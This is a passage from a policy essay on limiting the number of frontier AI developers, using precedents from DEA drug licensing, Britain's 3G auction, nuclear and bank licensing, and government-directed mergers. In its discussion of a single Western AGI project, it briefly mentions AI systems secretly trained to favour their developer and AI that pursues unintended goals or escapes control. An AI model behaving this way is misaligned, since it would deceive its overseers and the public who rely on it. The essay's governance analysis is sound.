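| Chattem | February 2001 | February 2006 | June 2007 |

Noramco argued that the DEA had to ask whether the market needed another importer. Judge Henderson (2004) disagreed in *Noramco of Delaware, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*. She read the clause as using a limit on numbers to control diversion, so the agency could reasonably skip the question of competition if a new importer would not make diversion harder to control. On this reading, the clause works much like a conditional entry standard.

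Penick won its registration over its rivals' objections and then went to court to keep Chattem out. In *Penick Corporation, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Henderson 2007), the court upheld Chattem's registration too, partly because quotas and inspections already gave the DEA control over how much Chattem produced. In 1995, the DEA had ended rivals' right to a hearing on applications from new manufacturers, to prevent abuse of that right, but it kept the right for applications from importers.

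The DEA then changed its reading. When it rejected a cannabis researcher's application in 2009, it required applicants to show both that they could prevent diversion and that existing supply or competition was inadequate. Howard's court accepted this reading as well. Both courts found the clause ambiguous and deferred to the agency, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abolished in 2024. A court considering the question now would have to decide for itself which reading is better.

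### One grower of research cannabis

From 1968 the University of Mississippi was the only legal source of cannabis for American researchers. It grew the crop under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), and NIDA decided which researchers to supply. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, applied to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to become a second grower. An administrative judge recommended approval, partly because NIDA had refused to supply some researchers who held other federal approvals. The DEA rejected the recommendation, and Craker lost his court challenge in 2013.

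The court accepted the DEA's argument that a market with one producer could be "adequately competitive", because NIDA supplied cannabis free or at cost and anyone could bid for the contract every five years. NIDA also had more than 1,000 kilograms in stock, over ninety times what Craker proposed to supply.

But researchers' complaints were largely about quality. Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* (2021) lists mould, old samples, limited variety and lower potency than local dispensaries offered. NIDA replied that no universal standard for mould existed, and acknowledged that it might store cannabis for up to ten years. Craker had raised quality before the DEA, which cited evidence that researchers were satisfied overall, and Craker dropped the point on appeal. Low prices and ample stock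 are poor evidence of competition if dissatisfied buyers have no other supplier.

In 2016 the DEA announced that it would register more marijuana growers, then spent years without approving or refusing any of them. By August 2019 it had 33 applications. Kayatta (2022), in *Craker v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, attributes part of the delay to a 2018 opinion in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that a drug treaty required the DEA to buy each grower's entire crop and control the wholesale trade. The applicants did not know about the opinion. The agency adopted rules to meet these requirements in December 2020 and offered agreements to several growers in May 2021 (DEA, 2021). Two of them have harvested their first crops, according to Marijuana Moment's *Federal Marijuana Monopoly Finally Ends As Two Companies Harvest Cannabis*.

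Licensing more growers did not immediately bring the university much competition for federal money. The University of Mississippi's *University Awarded New NIDA Contract* announces a $2 million order and describes the university as one of eight approved growers. By July 2025 the DEA had licensed at least ten other growers, but none had a federal supply contract, according to MJBizDaily's *Ole Miss loses federal contract to grow research-grade marijuana* (2025). The university's contract is due to end in 2028.

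DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) moved medical marijuana grown under state licences to schedule III in April 2026, so the clause limiting numbers no longer applies to it. Nearly 7,000 businesses had applied for federal registration by the end of October (Angell, *Nearly 7,000 Marijuana Businesses Have Applied For Federal Protections*, 2026). Many are dispensaries, so the figure is not directly comparable with the number of research growers.

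### Britain's auction of five 3G licences

Spectrum licences are limited in number for a physical reason. Networks that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other. Britain had 60 megahertz (MHz) in each direction for 3G, and a workable network needed about 10 MHz each way. Ministers first planned four licences. *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002), by Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer, economists who helped design the auction, explains why this was a problem. Britain already had four mobile operators with masts, customers and well-known brands, so newcomers would expect to lose to them and might not bother to bid.

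The government later found room for five licences. Each bidder could win only one, so at least one had to go to a newcomer. Officials also reserved licence A, one of the two largest, for a newcomer. Otherwise, a newcomer would probably have ended up with a small licence. The newcomer could use an established operator's existing network while it built its own.

Thirteen companies bid, nine of them newcomers, and the auction lasted 150 rounds.

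| Licence | Paired spectrum | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (newcomers only) | 2 × 15 MHz | TIW, backed by Hutchison (later Three) | £4.38 billion |
| B | 2 × 15 MHz | Vodafone | £5.96 billion |
| C | 2 × 10 MHz | BT (later O2) | £4.03 billion |
| D | 2 × 10 MHz | One2One (later T-Mobile) | £4.00 billion |
| E | 2 × 10 MHz | Orange | £4.10 billion |

The licences sold for about £22.5 billion in total. Licence A included slightly more spectrum than Licence B, counting an extra unpaired block, but sold for £1.6 billion less because Vodafone and the other established operators could not bid for it. That difference is roughly the revenue the government gave up to get a stronger entrant.

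Later that year, Germany let the bidders determine the number of operators. It offered twelve blocks of spectrum, and each company could win two or three, so the auction could have produced four to six operators. It produced six, and two of the newcomers soon gave up.

Britain's five operators became four in 2010, when T-Mobile and Orange merged to form EE. The European Commission blocked a merger of Three and O2 in 2016. In 2025 Three, which had entered the market through the reserved licence, merged with Vodafone, an established rival, after the companies committed to the competition authority that they would invest in their network and temporarily limit some prices. This left three network operators.

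### Designing a cap of three AI developers

Any numerical cap involves the same five decisions, which the DEA and the British government made very differently.

| Decision | Bulk narcotics | British 3G |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the number | The DEA, one application at a time | Ministers, before the auction |
| How officials choose the holders | Review of each applicant | Auction, with one licence reserved |
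| Who keeps the scarcity profit | Mainly manufacturers | Mainly taxpayers, through the bids |
| Whether holders can sell | Only with the DEA's consent | Not at first, though the companies could merge |
| When officials review the number | When a company applies | No fixed date; the original licences ran to 2021 |

If Congress let only three American companies train models above some compute threshold, it would have no calculation like the radio engineers' to justify three rather than two or six. Legislators would have to weigh the danger of a race against the benefits of competition, or start from the number of labs that inspectors could watch closely.

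A simple economic model, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives an idea of what the restriction would be worth to the companies that remained. If $n$ identical companies choose how much to sell, each one's profit is

$$\pi(n)=\frac{K}{(n+1)^2}$$

where $K$ depends on demand and costs. A cut from six companies to three raises each survivor's profit from $K/49$ to $K/16$, about threefold. The industry's total profit rises by 53%, and the gap between price and cost by 75%. Real AI labs are far from identical, and cheap open-weight models would hold prices down, but the holders of the three licences would still have a strong reason to defend the cap.

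Officials could give the licences to the top three American labs, but the third-ranked lab would have been SpaceXAI in mid-July 2026 and Google in late November. An expert panel could consider safety records as well, but applicants would have a strong reason to lobby it.

An auction would leave less to officials' judgement and recover some of the scarcity profit. If three licences were for sale and five labs valued a licence at $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $50 billion and $20 billion, bidding in a rising auction would stop when the price reached $50 billion and only three labs remained. The government would collect $150 billion, and the winners would keep the remaining $90 billion of value. If the government gave the same labs the licences free, they would keep all $240 billion. With only three qualified bidders, the auction price could be close to zero.

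An auction could favour a lab that planned to spend little on safety, because it could afford to bid more. Officials would therefore need to screen bidders first and keep inspecting the winners. An auction would also favour labs with rich parent companies, such as Google and Meta, over start-ups that might develop better models.

Reserving a licence for an entrant would be much harder than it was in Britain, which had one more licence than it had operators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already lead the American field, so if Congress issued three licences and reserved one for an entrant, at least one of these companies would have to stop frontier training. A cap one above the present number of developers would avoid this, but it would let the field grow.

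A ban on selling licences would not be enough to keep three separate holders, because one holder could still buy another. Britain's operators consolidated mainly through mergers. The law would have to specify whether a merged company keeps both licences or returns one for another company to use. If it returned one, the number of developers could recover. Allowing free resale also causes problems. When the United States awarded mobile licences by lottery in the 1980s, many winners sold them to telephone companies.

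Twenty-year terms like Britain's would be far too long for an industry whose rankings change within weeks. But a company might not build a data centre if it could lose its licence the next year. One compromise would be to give each licence a six-year term and have one expire every two years. A strong newcomer would then wait at most two years for a chance to compete, and Congress could change the number of licences without cancelling a current one.

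A cap on the number of companies would also do little to limit the total computing power used for training. If Meta and SpaceXAI lost the right to train frontier models, they could rent their chips to the licence holders, as xAI has already done with Anthropic. The three remaining labs might then advance faster. Congress could prevent this with quotas like the DEA's, which would set a total for training compute and give each developer a share. But a lab could still put its whole share into one very powerful model, so officials would also need to limit individual training runs.

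### MAGIC, a worldwide cap of one

The clearest proposal for a fixed number of AI developers is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper proposes giving a single international institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from doing so, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

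Governments would not have to choose among existing labs, because they would create the one permitted developer themselves. Members would share its benefits, so the profit from scarcity would not go to private shareholders. If every important country joined and enforced the ban, the consortium would have no rival to race against. By design, the plan does not cover whether countries would agree to it or exactly how they would enforce it, which are probably its hardest parts.

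A monopoly would also concentrate power and make mistakes harder to notice. American cannabis researchers could compare the university's product with what dispensaries sold, but under MAGIC, nobody outside the consortium could legally build a comparable system to check its work or offer users an alternative.

A less drastic arrangement could follow the cannabis rules of 2020, which allow several growers but give one government agency control of the wholesale trade. Under a similar treaty for AI, several labs could train models in secure facilities while one international body decided which models they could release. This would preserve some competition in research, but the labs could still race one another inside those facilities.

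## Licences open to all who meet a standard: nuclear power and banking

In nuclear power and banking, any company that meets the standard can in principle get a licence. Yet the United States approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and only four new banks opened from 2010 to 2015. In both cases, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in entry came from the rules and how much from the economy.

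### Building and operating a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally required a company to get a construction permit to build a reactor and then a separate operating licence to run it. The company therefore spent most of its money before it knew whether it could sell any electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority started building Watts Bar 1 in 1973 and received its operating licence in 1996, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves construction of first nuclear units in 30 years* (2012).

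Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a combined licence instead. The company and the NRC agree beforehand which inspections and tests the plant must pass, and the company may run the plant once it has passed them. Southern Company received the first combined licence in February 2012, for two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia, almost four years after applying.

An AI developer that needed one licence to train a model and another to release it would run the same risk as the builders of Watts Bar. A combined licence would reduce that risk, but officials would have to set the tests before anyone knew what the model could do.

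Applicants also pay for the time NRC staff spend on their applications. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026) gives the rate as $337 an hour, or $154 for certain work on advanced reactors. A review that took 50,000 staff hours would cost $16.9 million at the full rate and $7.7 million at the reduced one. Preparing the application can cost far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million on the information needed for its design application. Southern and its partners had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing the Vogtle site by the time the NRC approved construction.

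### Why construction approvals stopped

The trouble behind the gap started before the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people blame for it. The last construction permit was issued a year before the accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident brought new orders almost to a halt, according to CBS News' *Nuclear regulators OK 1st new plant since '78*.

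One cause was slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then less than half as fast. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting the old growth rate to continue no longer needed them.

Interest rates made matters worse, because a utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything. A utility that borrows $1 billion in equal amounts over ten years owes about $260 million in interest by the end at a rate of 5%, and about $1 billion at 15%. Waiting two more years for an operating licence then adds about $130 million at 5% and $650 million at 15%. Short-term rates passed 16% in 1981, so a licensing delay that a utility could have afforded in the 1960s might by then have ruined the project.

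Cost overruns are hard to separate from regulation. The NRC tightened its safety rules after Three Mile Island, and some owners had to rebuild parts of unfinished plants. EIA also blames the two-step process for significant delays and higher costs. Poor management and inexperienced builders caused overruns too.

The years after 2012 are a useful test because a company with a combined licence does not have to apply a second time. Southern expected the Vogtle reactors to cost $14 billion and start in 2016 and 2017, but they cost more than $30 billion and started in 2023 and 2024. The NRC approved combined licences for twelve other reactors, and none has entered service. Scientific American's *Nuclear Reactor Approved in U.S. for First Time Since 1978* predicted in 2012 that no wave of construction would follow. Safety rules may account for part of the high building costs, but regulators were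 clearly not turning away companies that were otherwise ready to build.

### Faster reactor licensing since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on applications to build and operate reactors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A year later the NRC (2026) reported that it had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. It had also issued TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades.

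The most important change for newcomers is probably Part 53, a set of rules finished in March 2026. The older rules assumed that a reactor used ordinary water for cooling, as existing American plants do, so a company with a different design had to request exemptions. The NRC says this will no longer be necessary. Officials expect the new rules to cut reviews to 18 months or less and possibly halve application costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

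AI rules could accidentally create a similar obstacle. If officials wrote a licensing standard on the assumption that every frontier model comes from one huge training run in one data centre, a start-up with a different method would have to persuade them to make an exception, while OpenAI and Google would not.

Later changes shortened other steps. In October the NRC made it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. It also set up faster tracks for contested licence hearings, which should take about a year in most cases and six months in the simplest, according to Newsroom America. In November it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and the more serious safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*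 (2026). This saves time partly by giving up some outside scrutiny, and a mistake might not show for years. It is too early to say whether the reforms will produce more reactor companies, since TerraPower still has to build its plant at a price customers will pay.

### What a new bank needs

The founders of an American bank need a charter (permission to operate as a bank) from a state or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. To accept insured deposits, they must also satisfy the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines their business plan and their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich 2014), a Federal Reserve study, found that the median state charged a filing fee of $3,000 and required $1.5 million in capital. Georgia required $3 million, and New York might require more than $30 million for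 a bank in New York City.

In 2009 the FDIC extended the period in which a new bank had to follow its original plan from three years to seven, and in 2016 it returned to three. Seven years would be a serious burden in a fast-moving industry such as AI, where a start-up held to its 2019 plan until 2026 could hardly have stayed near the frontier.

### New banks after 1935

Before the Banking Act of 1935, states and the federal government competed to charter banks. Afterwards, almost every new bank wanted federal deposit insurance, and federal officials could refuse it if they thought a town did not need another bank. Such a test lets officials limit the number of companies even when every applicant is competent and well funded.

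*Entry in commercial banking* (Peltzman, 1965) compared the years before the law with 1936–1962 and estimated that the entry rules cut the rate of bank formation by at least half. Simple averages show a similar drop. From 1921 to 1935, excluding 1933 and 1934, when many closed banks reopened, new banks each year averaged about 1.7% of the number already operating. From 1936 to 1962, they averaged 0.7%.

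Peltzman's exact estimate is doubtful because he treated bank profits as independent of the rules, although keeping out competitors raises profits. Later economists who allowed for this found a smaller but still substantial effect. The earlier period was also an odd benchmark, since thousands of banks failed during it.

Later events support Peltzman's view that officials' decisions mattered. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency in November 1961, approved charters much more freely than his predecessors. Bank formation rose quickly, fell back by 1966 and then rose again. Its average for 1962–1983 was about the same as before the 1935 law, although Congress had not repealed the entry rules.

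### The fall in new banks after 2008

The number of new banks fell from 145 in 2006 to less than one per year after the financial crisis. Adams and Gramlich tried to estimate how much of this drop would have happened without new regulation. They used records from about 3,100 counties to predict the number of new banks from population, income, interest rates and other local conditions. They also included a variable for the period starting in 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large set of financial rules.

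| Conditions in the model | Predicted new banks a year | Fall from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 economy, no shift in 2010 | 136 | – |
| 2013 economy, no shift in 2010 | 34 | 75% |
| 2006 economy, with the 2010 shift | 9 | 94% |

The weak economy and low interest rates alone would therefore have prevented about three-quarters of new banks from opening. The 2010 shift might have prevented even more, but it includes everything else that changed around then, such as investors' fear of another crisis. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to about 93% of the fall.

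The two percentages add up to more than 100 because some founders had both reasons to stay out. If the economy leaves a quarter of the founders and the 2010 shift leaves about 6% of those, the prediction is

$$136\times0.25\times0.064\approx2$$

This makes it impossible to say exactly how much each cause contributed. It also means a government could remove a burdensome rule and see almost no new entrants until the economy improved.

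Two other facts count against regulation as the main cause. Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new areas, even though the FDIC's seven-year rule did not apply to them. New banks' profit margins on lending had long followed short-term interest rates, with a correlation of 0.92, so near-zero rates were bound to hurt them.

But interest rates went above 5% in 2023, and only nine new banks opened. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, studied data from 1960 to 2023 and found that technology had the largest effect on bank formation. A big bank can now serve a distant town through an app, so there is less reason to start a bank there.

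They measured technology by business investment in computers and software, and regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Both measures are crude, because the Federal Register covers every industry and computer investment has grown so steadily that it could reflect other long-term trends. A typical increase in computer investment reduced the predicted number of banks by 88 from an average of 182. A typical increase in Federal Register pages reduced it by 34, and a typical increase in opening capital reduced it by 57. Together, those two increases reduced it by about 80, so regulation was not a minor factor historically.

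Today, however, relaxing the rules might not lead to many more new banks. Jones and colleagues estimate in one passage that easing both burdens by a typical amount would add 13 new banks a year, and in another that it would add five or six. The higher figure fits their separate estimates better. Both are far below the average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006.

### Lenders without a charter

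While regulators controlled who could open a bank, much of the business moved to companies that did not need a charter. In the 1970s, federal rules limited the interest banks could pay on savings, even when market rates were far higher. Investment companies responded with money market funds, which bought short-term debt and passed the interest on to savers. The funds held more than $200 billion by 1982. *Regulatory Change Then and Now* cites banking as an example of rules that markets gradually weakened, partly because the rules encouraged people to find ways around them.

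Other companies exploited the legal definition of a bank. For some purposes, federal law counted a company as a bank only if it both accepted deposits that customers could withdraw on demand and made business loans. A company could avoid the rules by doing only one of the two, until Congress closed most of the gap in 1987. Lenders without bank charters now make more than half of American home loans.

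The government still ended up responsible for these companies. When savers rushed to withdraw from money market funds in September 2008, the Treasury guaranteed the funds, even though deposit insurance did not cover them.

The AI counterpart would be a company that offers nearly the same capabilities without doing anything that requires a licence. If the licence applied to training runs above a compute threshold, the company could stay below it by adapting an existing model such as Moonshot's Kimi. If the rule applied only to models that were both very large and publicly released, a lab could avoid it by training a very large model and keeping it for its own use.

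A company that adapts Kimi would fall behind if Moonshot stopped publishing weights. A licence might therefore limit the number of frontier developers without limiting the number of companies with dangerous capabilities. To prevent this, regulators would need some rules that applied to capabilities however a company obtained them.

### Numerical caps compared with open standards

A cap gives officials direct control over the number of licence holders. A standard affects the number mainly through cost, which the economic model used earlier for a cap of three can illustrate. If each of $n$ companies earns $K/(n+1)^2$ before fixed costs, and must pay $F$ a year for development and $S$ to meet the standard, companies will enter until

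$$n=\left\lfloor\sqrt{\frac{K}{F+S}}-1\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose $K$ is $245 billion a year and development costs each company $5 billion.

| Situation | No policy | Standard costing $5 billion a year | Cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Development cost halves | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| $K$ doubles as demand grows | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The standard at first cuts the number of companies from six to three, but the number returns to six when demand doubles. To keep it at three, officials would have to keep raising the cost of meeting the standard, whether or not this improved safety. Under a cap, they would instead have to keep turning away capable companies as development became cheaper.

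The audits and risk plans in the 2026 bills would probably cost far less than $5 billion a year, so their cost would drive out few companies.

A cap forces officials to choose among qualified companies, while a clear standard requires them only to decide whether each applicant qualifies. A vague standard, such as the former test of whether a town needed another bank, gives them much of the same power as a cap. Having more than one licensing agency can limit this power. *Policies for a More Competitive Financial System* argues that a new bank refused by one authority may get a charter from another. *The Dual Banking System* argues instead that state and federal regulators compete by restricting entry. Founders who want insured deposits need the FDIC's approval whichever charter they choose.

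Either an open licence or a cap would probably be challenged in court, but a cap would be harder to defend. A company that failed a published safety test would have to show that the test was unreasonable or that officials had applied it wrongly, whereas a company excluded by a cap could argue that it had lost its business despite meeting every safety requirement. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court let the government refuse some broadcasters because there were not enough frequencies for everyone. Congress could not cite a similar physical limit on the number of AI developers, so it would need strong evidence that a larger number was itself dangerous.

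The best case for a cap is that a company with a very profitable licence may be more careful about safety, because it has more to lose if officials take the licence away. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) studies a nineteenth-century rule that doubled the capital needed to open a national bank in towns of more than 6,000 people. Where entry was easier, banks lent more but also took more risks and were more likely to fail in a crisis.

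This supports the idea that competition can encourage recklessness, although the owner of a small-town bank had far less power over a regulator than OpenAI would. If only three companies could train frontier models, revoking one licence would remove a third of the industry, and officials might not dare to do it. Under an open standard, they could revoke a licence with less disruption, and a new company could replace the old one. But a company gains little by being safer than the standard requires, so officials have to keep raising it as they learn more.

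### When a standard becomes a cap

New York passed a "free banking" law in 1838 that let people open a bank without a special act of the legislature, provided they backed its banknotes with bonds. Bodenhorn (2004) found that many small banks opened, but that bank capital per person did not grow significantly faster than in other states. Buying the bonds was about as great an obstacle as getting a charter from the legislature. The law increased competition much less than one would expect from the number of new banks.

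Slow decisions can have a similar effect. The NRC's new deadline is 18 months. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, it would grow about tenfold in that time, and a new lab that waited that long for permission to train would start with a badly outdated plan. If the licensing office had enough staff for only two full reviews a year, no more than two labs a year could enter, however many met the standard.

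A standard can also require something that nobody knows how to provide. ControlAI would require a robust safety case, but evaluators cannot yet reliably show that a very capable model will stay under control. Strictly enforcing this requirement on every company would stop frontier training. Exempting existing licence holders would let them continue but keep new companies out, which would cap the number of developers at its present level.

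## Mergers and takeovers directed by the state

Under a licensing standard, each company decides whether to stay in the field. Governments can also merge companies or take them over. No government is known to have forced two frontier AI labs to merge, so the best evidence comes from the aircraft, weapons and car industries.

### Britain's aircraft makers

Britain had about 15 aircraft companies in the late 1950s and too little military work to support them, according to Grace's Guide's *Hawker Siddeley Aviation*. In the secret UK Cabinet memorandum *The Aircraft Industry* (1957), Minister of Supply Aubrey Jones proposed using persuasion and government contracts to reduce the industry to fewer, larger companies.

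Duncan Sandys carried this out as minister of aviation. He asked for five groups: two making aircraft and guided weapons, one making helicopters and two making engines. He encouraged companies to merge by promising the groups most government orders and help with the cost of launching civil aircraft, but no law forced them to. Four months after his appointment, he told Parliament that the regrouping was almost complete (Hansard (1960)).

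Handley Page, a long-established bomber manufacturer, refused to join. Its local MP, Victor Goodhew, believed that it lost an order for air force transport planes because of this refusal, but a minister denied it. The company collapsed in 1970, and its air force work went to Hawker Siddeley, one of the merged groups (Hansard (1970)). Goodhew's suspicion is plausible because Sandys had openly promised to favour the groups. However, the cost of developing a small airliner, the Jetstream, had also risen sharply, which might have ruined the company anyway.

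The mergers didn't bring costs under control. By 1966 the minister of aviation, Fred Mulley, described "spiralling costs" and losses on civil projects. The two aircraft groups hardly competed, because officials shared out contracts to keep both busy. Mulley complained of awarding work by "Buggins' turn" and thought Britain probably needed only one main aircraft company (Hansard (1966)). But a government committee had blamed the industry's trouble mainly on a small home market, which mergers could not enlarge. In 1977 a Labour government nationalised both groups and combined them with Scottish Aviation to form British Aerospace.

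The aviation writer Oliver Stewart predicted in *Requiem for an Aircraft Industry* (1960) that nobody would be able to bring out a new aircraft or engine without the ministry's approval. The best-known newcomer, the light aircraft maker Beagle, went into receivership in 1969.

### American defence contractors

In 1993 the US defense secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest weapons companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norm Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta and named the dinner the Last Supper, recalled Aspin warning him that he probably wouldn't like what he was about to hear (WBUR's *The last supper* (2023)). Perry explained that the shrinking defense budget could not support all their companies. The Pentagon would reimburse some restructuring costs but would not choose the mergers.

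GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation and Options for Preserving Competition* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, found fewer main contractors in ten of the twelve markets that the Pentagon considered important. Some of the largest reductions were:

| Market | Contractors in 1990 | Contractors in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 4 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 |
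| Surface ships | 8 | 5 |
| Expendable rockets | 6 | 2 |

The dinner may not have caused much of this. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, points out that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen by two-thirds between 1982 and 1987. One study that Mullins cites found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending. Another concluded that the industry would have consolidated without official approval. Mullins accepts that the policy may have sped up the mergers and helped some avoid deserved antitrust challenges.

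The effects on cost and competition are also disputed. In 1998 GAO found little evidence of harm to weapons programmes, but many of the mergers were still recent. Pentagon officials decided in 2004 that consolidation had not gone too far, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry*. In 2025 Mullins described an industry that could not meet demand and took far too long to deliver, though she blamed much of this on how the government buys weapons.

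The number of rocket suppliers fell further in 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two left in 1998, combined their launch businesses. SpaceX, founded in 2002, won certification to launch national security satellites in 2015 and has since overtaken the combined business. It took most of two decades, and an entrant with a much cheaper rocket, for the Pentagon's field of suppliers to grow again.

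### Japan's carmakers

In 1961, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry proposed sorting the country's roughly ten carmakers into three groups and discouraging new carmakers. Officials feared that small companies would not survive once Japan opened its market to American imports. A 1963 bill would have given the ministry stronger powers to reorganise industries, but banks and many manufacturers opposed it, and Japan's parliament never passed it.

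Soichiro Honda, whose company made motorcycles, objected publicly to being told what he could build. His company hurried out a small truck and a sports car in 1963, so that it would already be a vehicle manufacturer if the bill became law. The ministry helped bring about one large merger, when Nissan absorbed Prince in 1966. But with Honda's arrival, Japan still had nine carmakers at the end of the decade. In 1982 Honda became the first Japanese company to build cars in the United States.

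Britain and the Pentagon were the main customers of the industries they wanted to merge, which gave them leverage that the Japanese ministry lacked. Military work made up at least 70% of the British aircraft industry's business, whereas Japanese carmakers sold mostly to the public. AI labs are closer to the carmakers in this respect. In May 2026, Anthropic had annualized sales of almost $47 billion, mainly to businesses, and it stayed at the frontier through a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. The US government therefore could not merge the labs simply by threatening to buy elsewhere.

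### A single Western project

The most drastic AI proposals would leave one Western developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, considers two ways to do this: merging all Western projects or closing all but the leader. "Western" here mostly means American. Either method would have reduced the six labs that led Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2026 to three: the American project, Moonshot and Z.ai.

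A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by combining its own labs. The American project might also become bureaucratic, and stopping it would be politically difficult for a government that had created it to beat China. Moonshot is only about three months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if a merger disrupted research for longer than that.

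Merging labs could also help security in some ways and harm it in others. Guards and engineers would have fewer separate systems to protect, and the government would probably help. However, a project that held all of America's best models would attract more determined attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. It might also have more employees than the labs it replaced. If three labs with 100 employees each became one national project with 1,000, more people could leak secrets.

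Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentrated power. Competing labs have the expertise to notice when a rival is hiding something, such as an AI system secretly trained to favour its developer. They also have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, which gives the rest of society access. A single project would face neither check and would work closely with the president, which would make a coup easier. Congress could require the project to let private companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could drop that requirement.

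They conclude that centralising probably does more harm than good, though they are very unsure. They would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation could not restrain competing labs, or if someone designed convincing limits on the project's power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power to reduce that danger.

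The best reply, made in the online discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis, compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project has an independent chance $p$ of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among $n$ projects is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each project has an independent 5% chance of building an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does so is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. This argument assumes that a safe system built a few months earlier would give little protection, because attack is easier than defence. The calculation overstates the benefit of merging if labs use similar methods, since they would then tend to fail together. A single project could also train six models, each with its own chance of being unsafe.

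Those who favored having several projects answered that one careful lab could protect the others by finding a reliable safety method or by showing that standard training produces dangerous AI. Their critic doubted that companies would give such valuable research to competitors. I find the critic more persuasive about voluntary sharing, but a government could require labs to share this research without merging them.

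Another reply was that having several projects could make theft more likely, even if each were harder to steal from. If a spy has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model, but a 33% chance of stealing each of three labs' models, the chance of at least one theft rises from 50% to about 70%. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that the important question is whether security is good enough, and that the government could probably protect two to five projects. Others in the discussion thought the main advantage of a single project was that it would slow progress considerably, giving researchers more time to make AI safe.

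After further debate, one defender of the original argument still preferred two projects to one, but also preferred two to six. That position would justify merging some labs without creating a monopoly.

### Public shares and public ownership

In June 2026 American politicians began seriously debating public ownership of AI companies, though mainly as a way to share the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest companies through a one-time tax paid in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that a public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans and appoint directors. Sanders wanted the government to use its votes to block decisions that would harm the public.

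OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake since early 2025. The talks with officials were about shares that companies would give voluntarily, with the returns used for things such as household dividends. President Trump spoke favourably of a "partnership" with the labs. According to American Action Forum's *AI*, Congress would have to set up a fund to receive OpenAI's shares, choose an agency to hold them and decide how to spend the proceeds.

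David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, but opposed it. His deeper objection was that a government that owned AI companies could use their systems to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and rewrite history (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). This objection applies much more strongly to Sanders's plan, which would give the government votes and board seats, than to a donated minority stake that only pays dividends.

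A government that buys shares in AI developers does not by itself reduce their number. If it owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, there would still be two companies training separate models. Britain's Short Brothers was about 70% state-owned in 1960 and remained a separate aircraft maker. The number would fall only if the government used its shareholder votes to merge the companies or stop one from training models.

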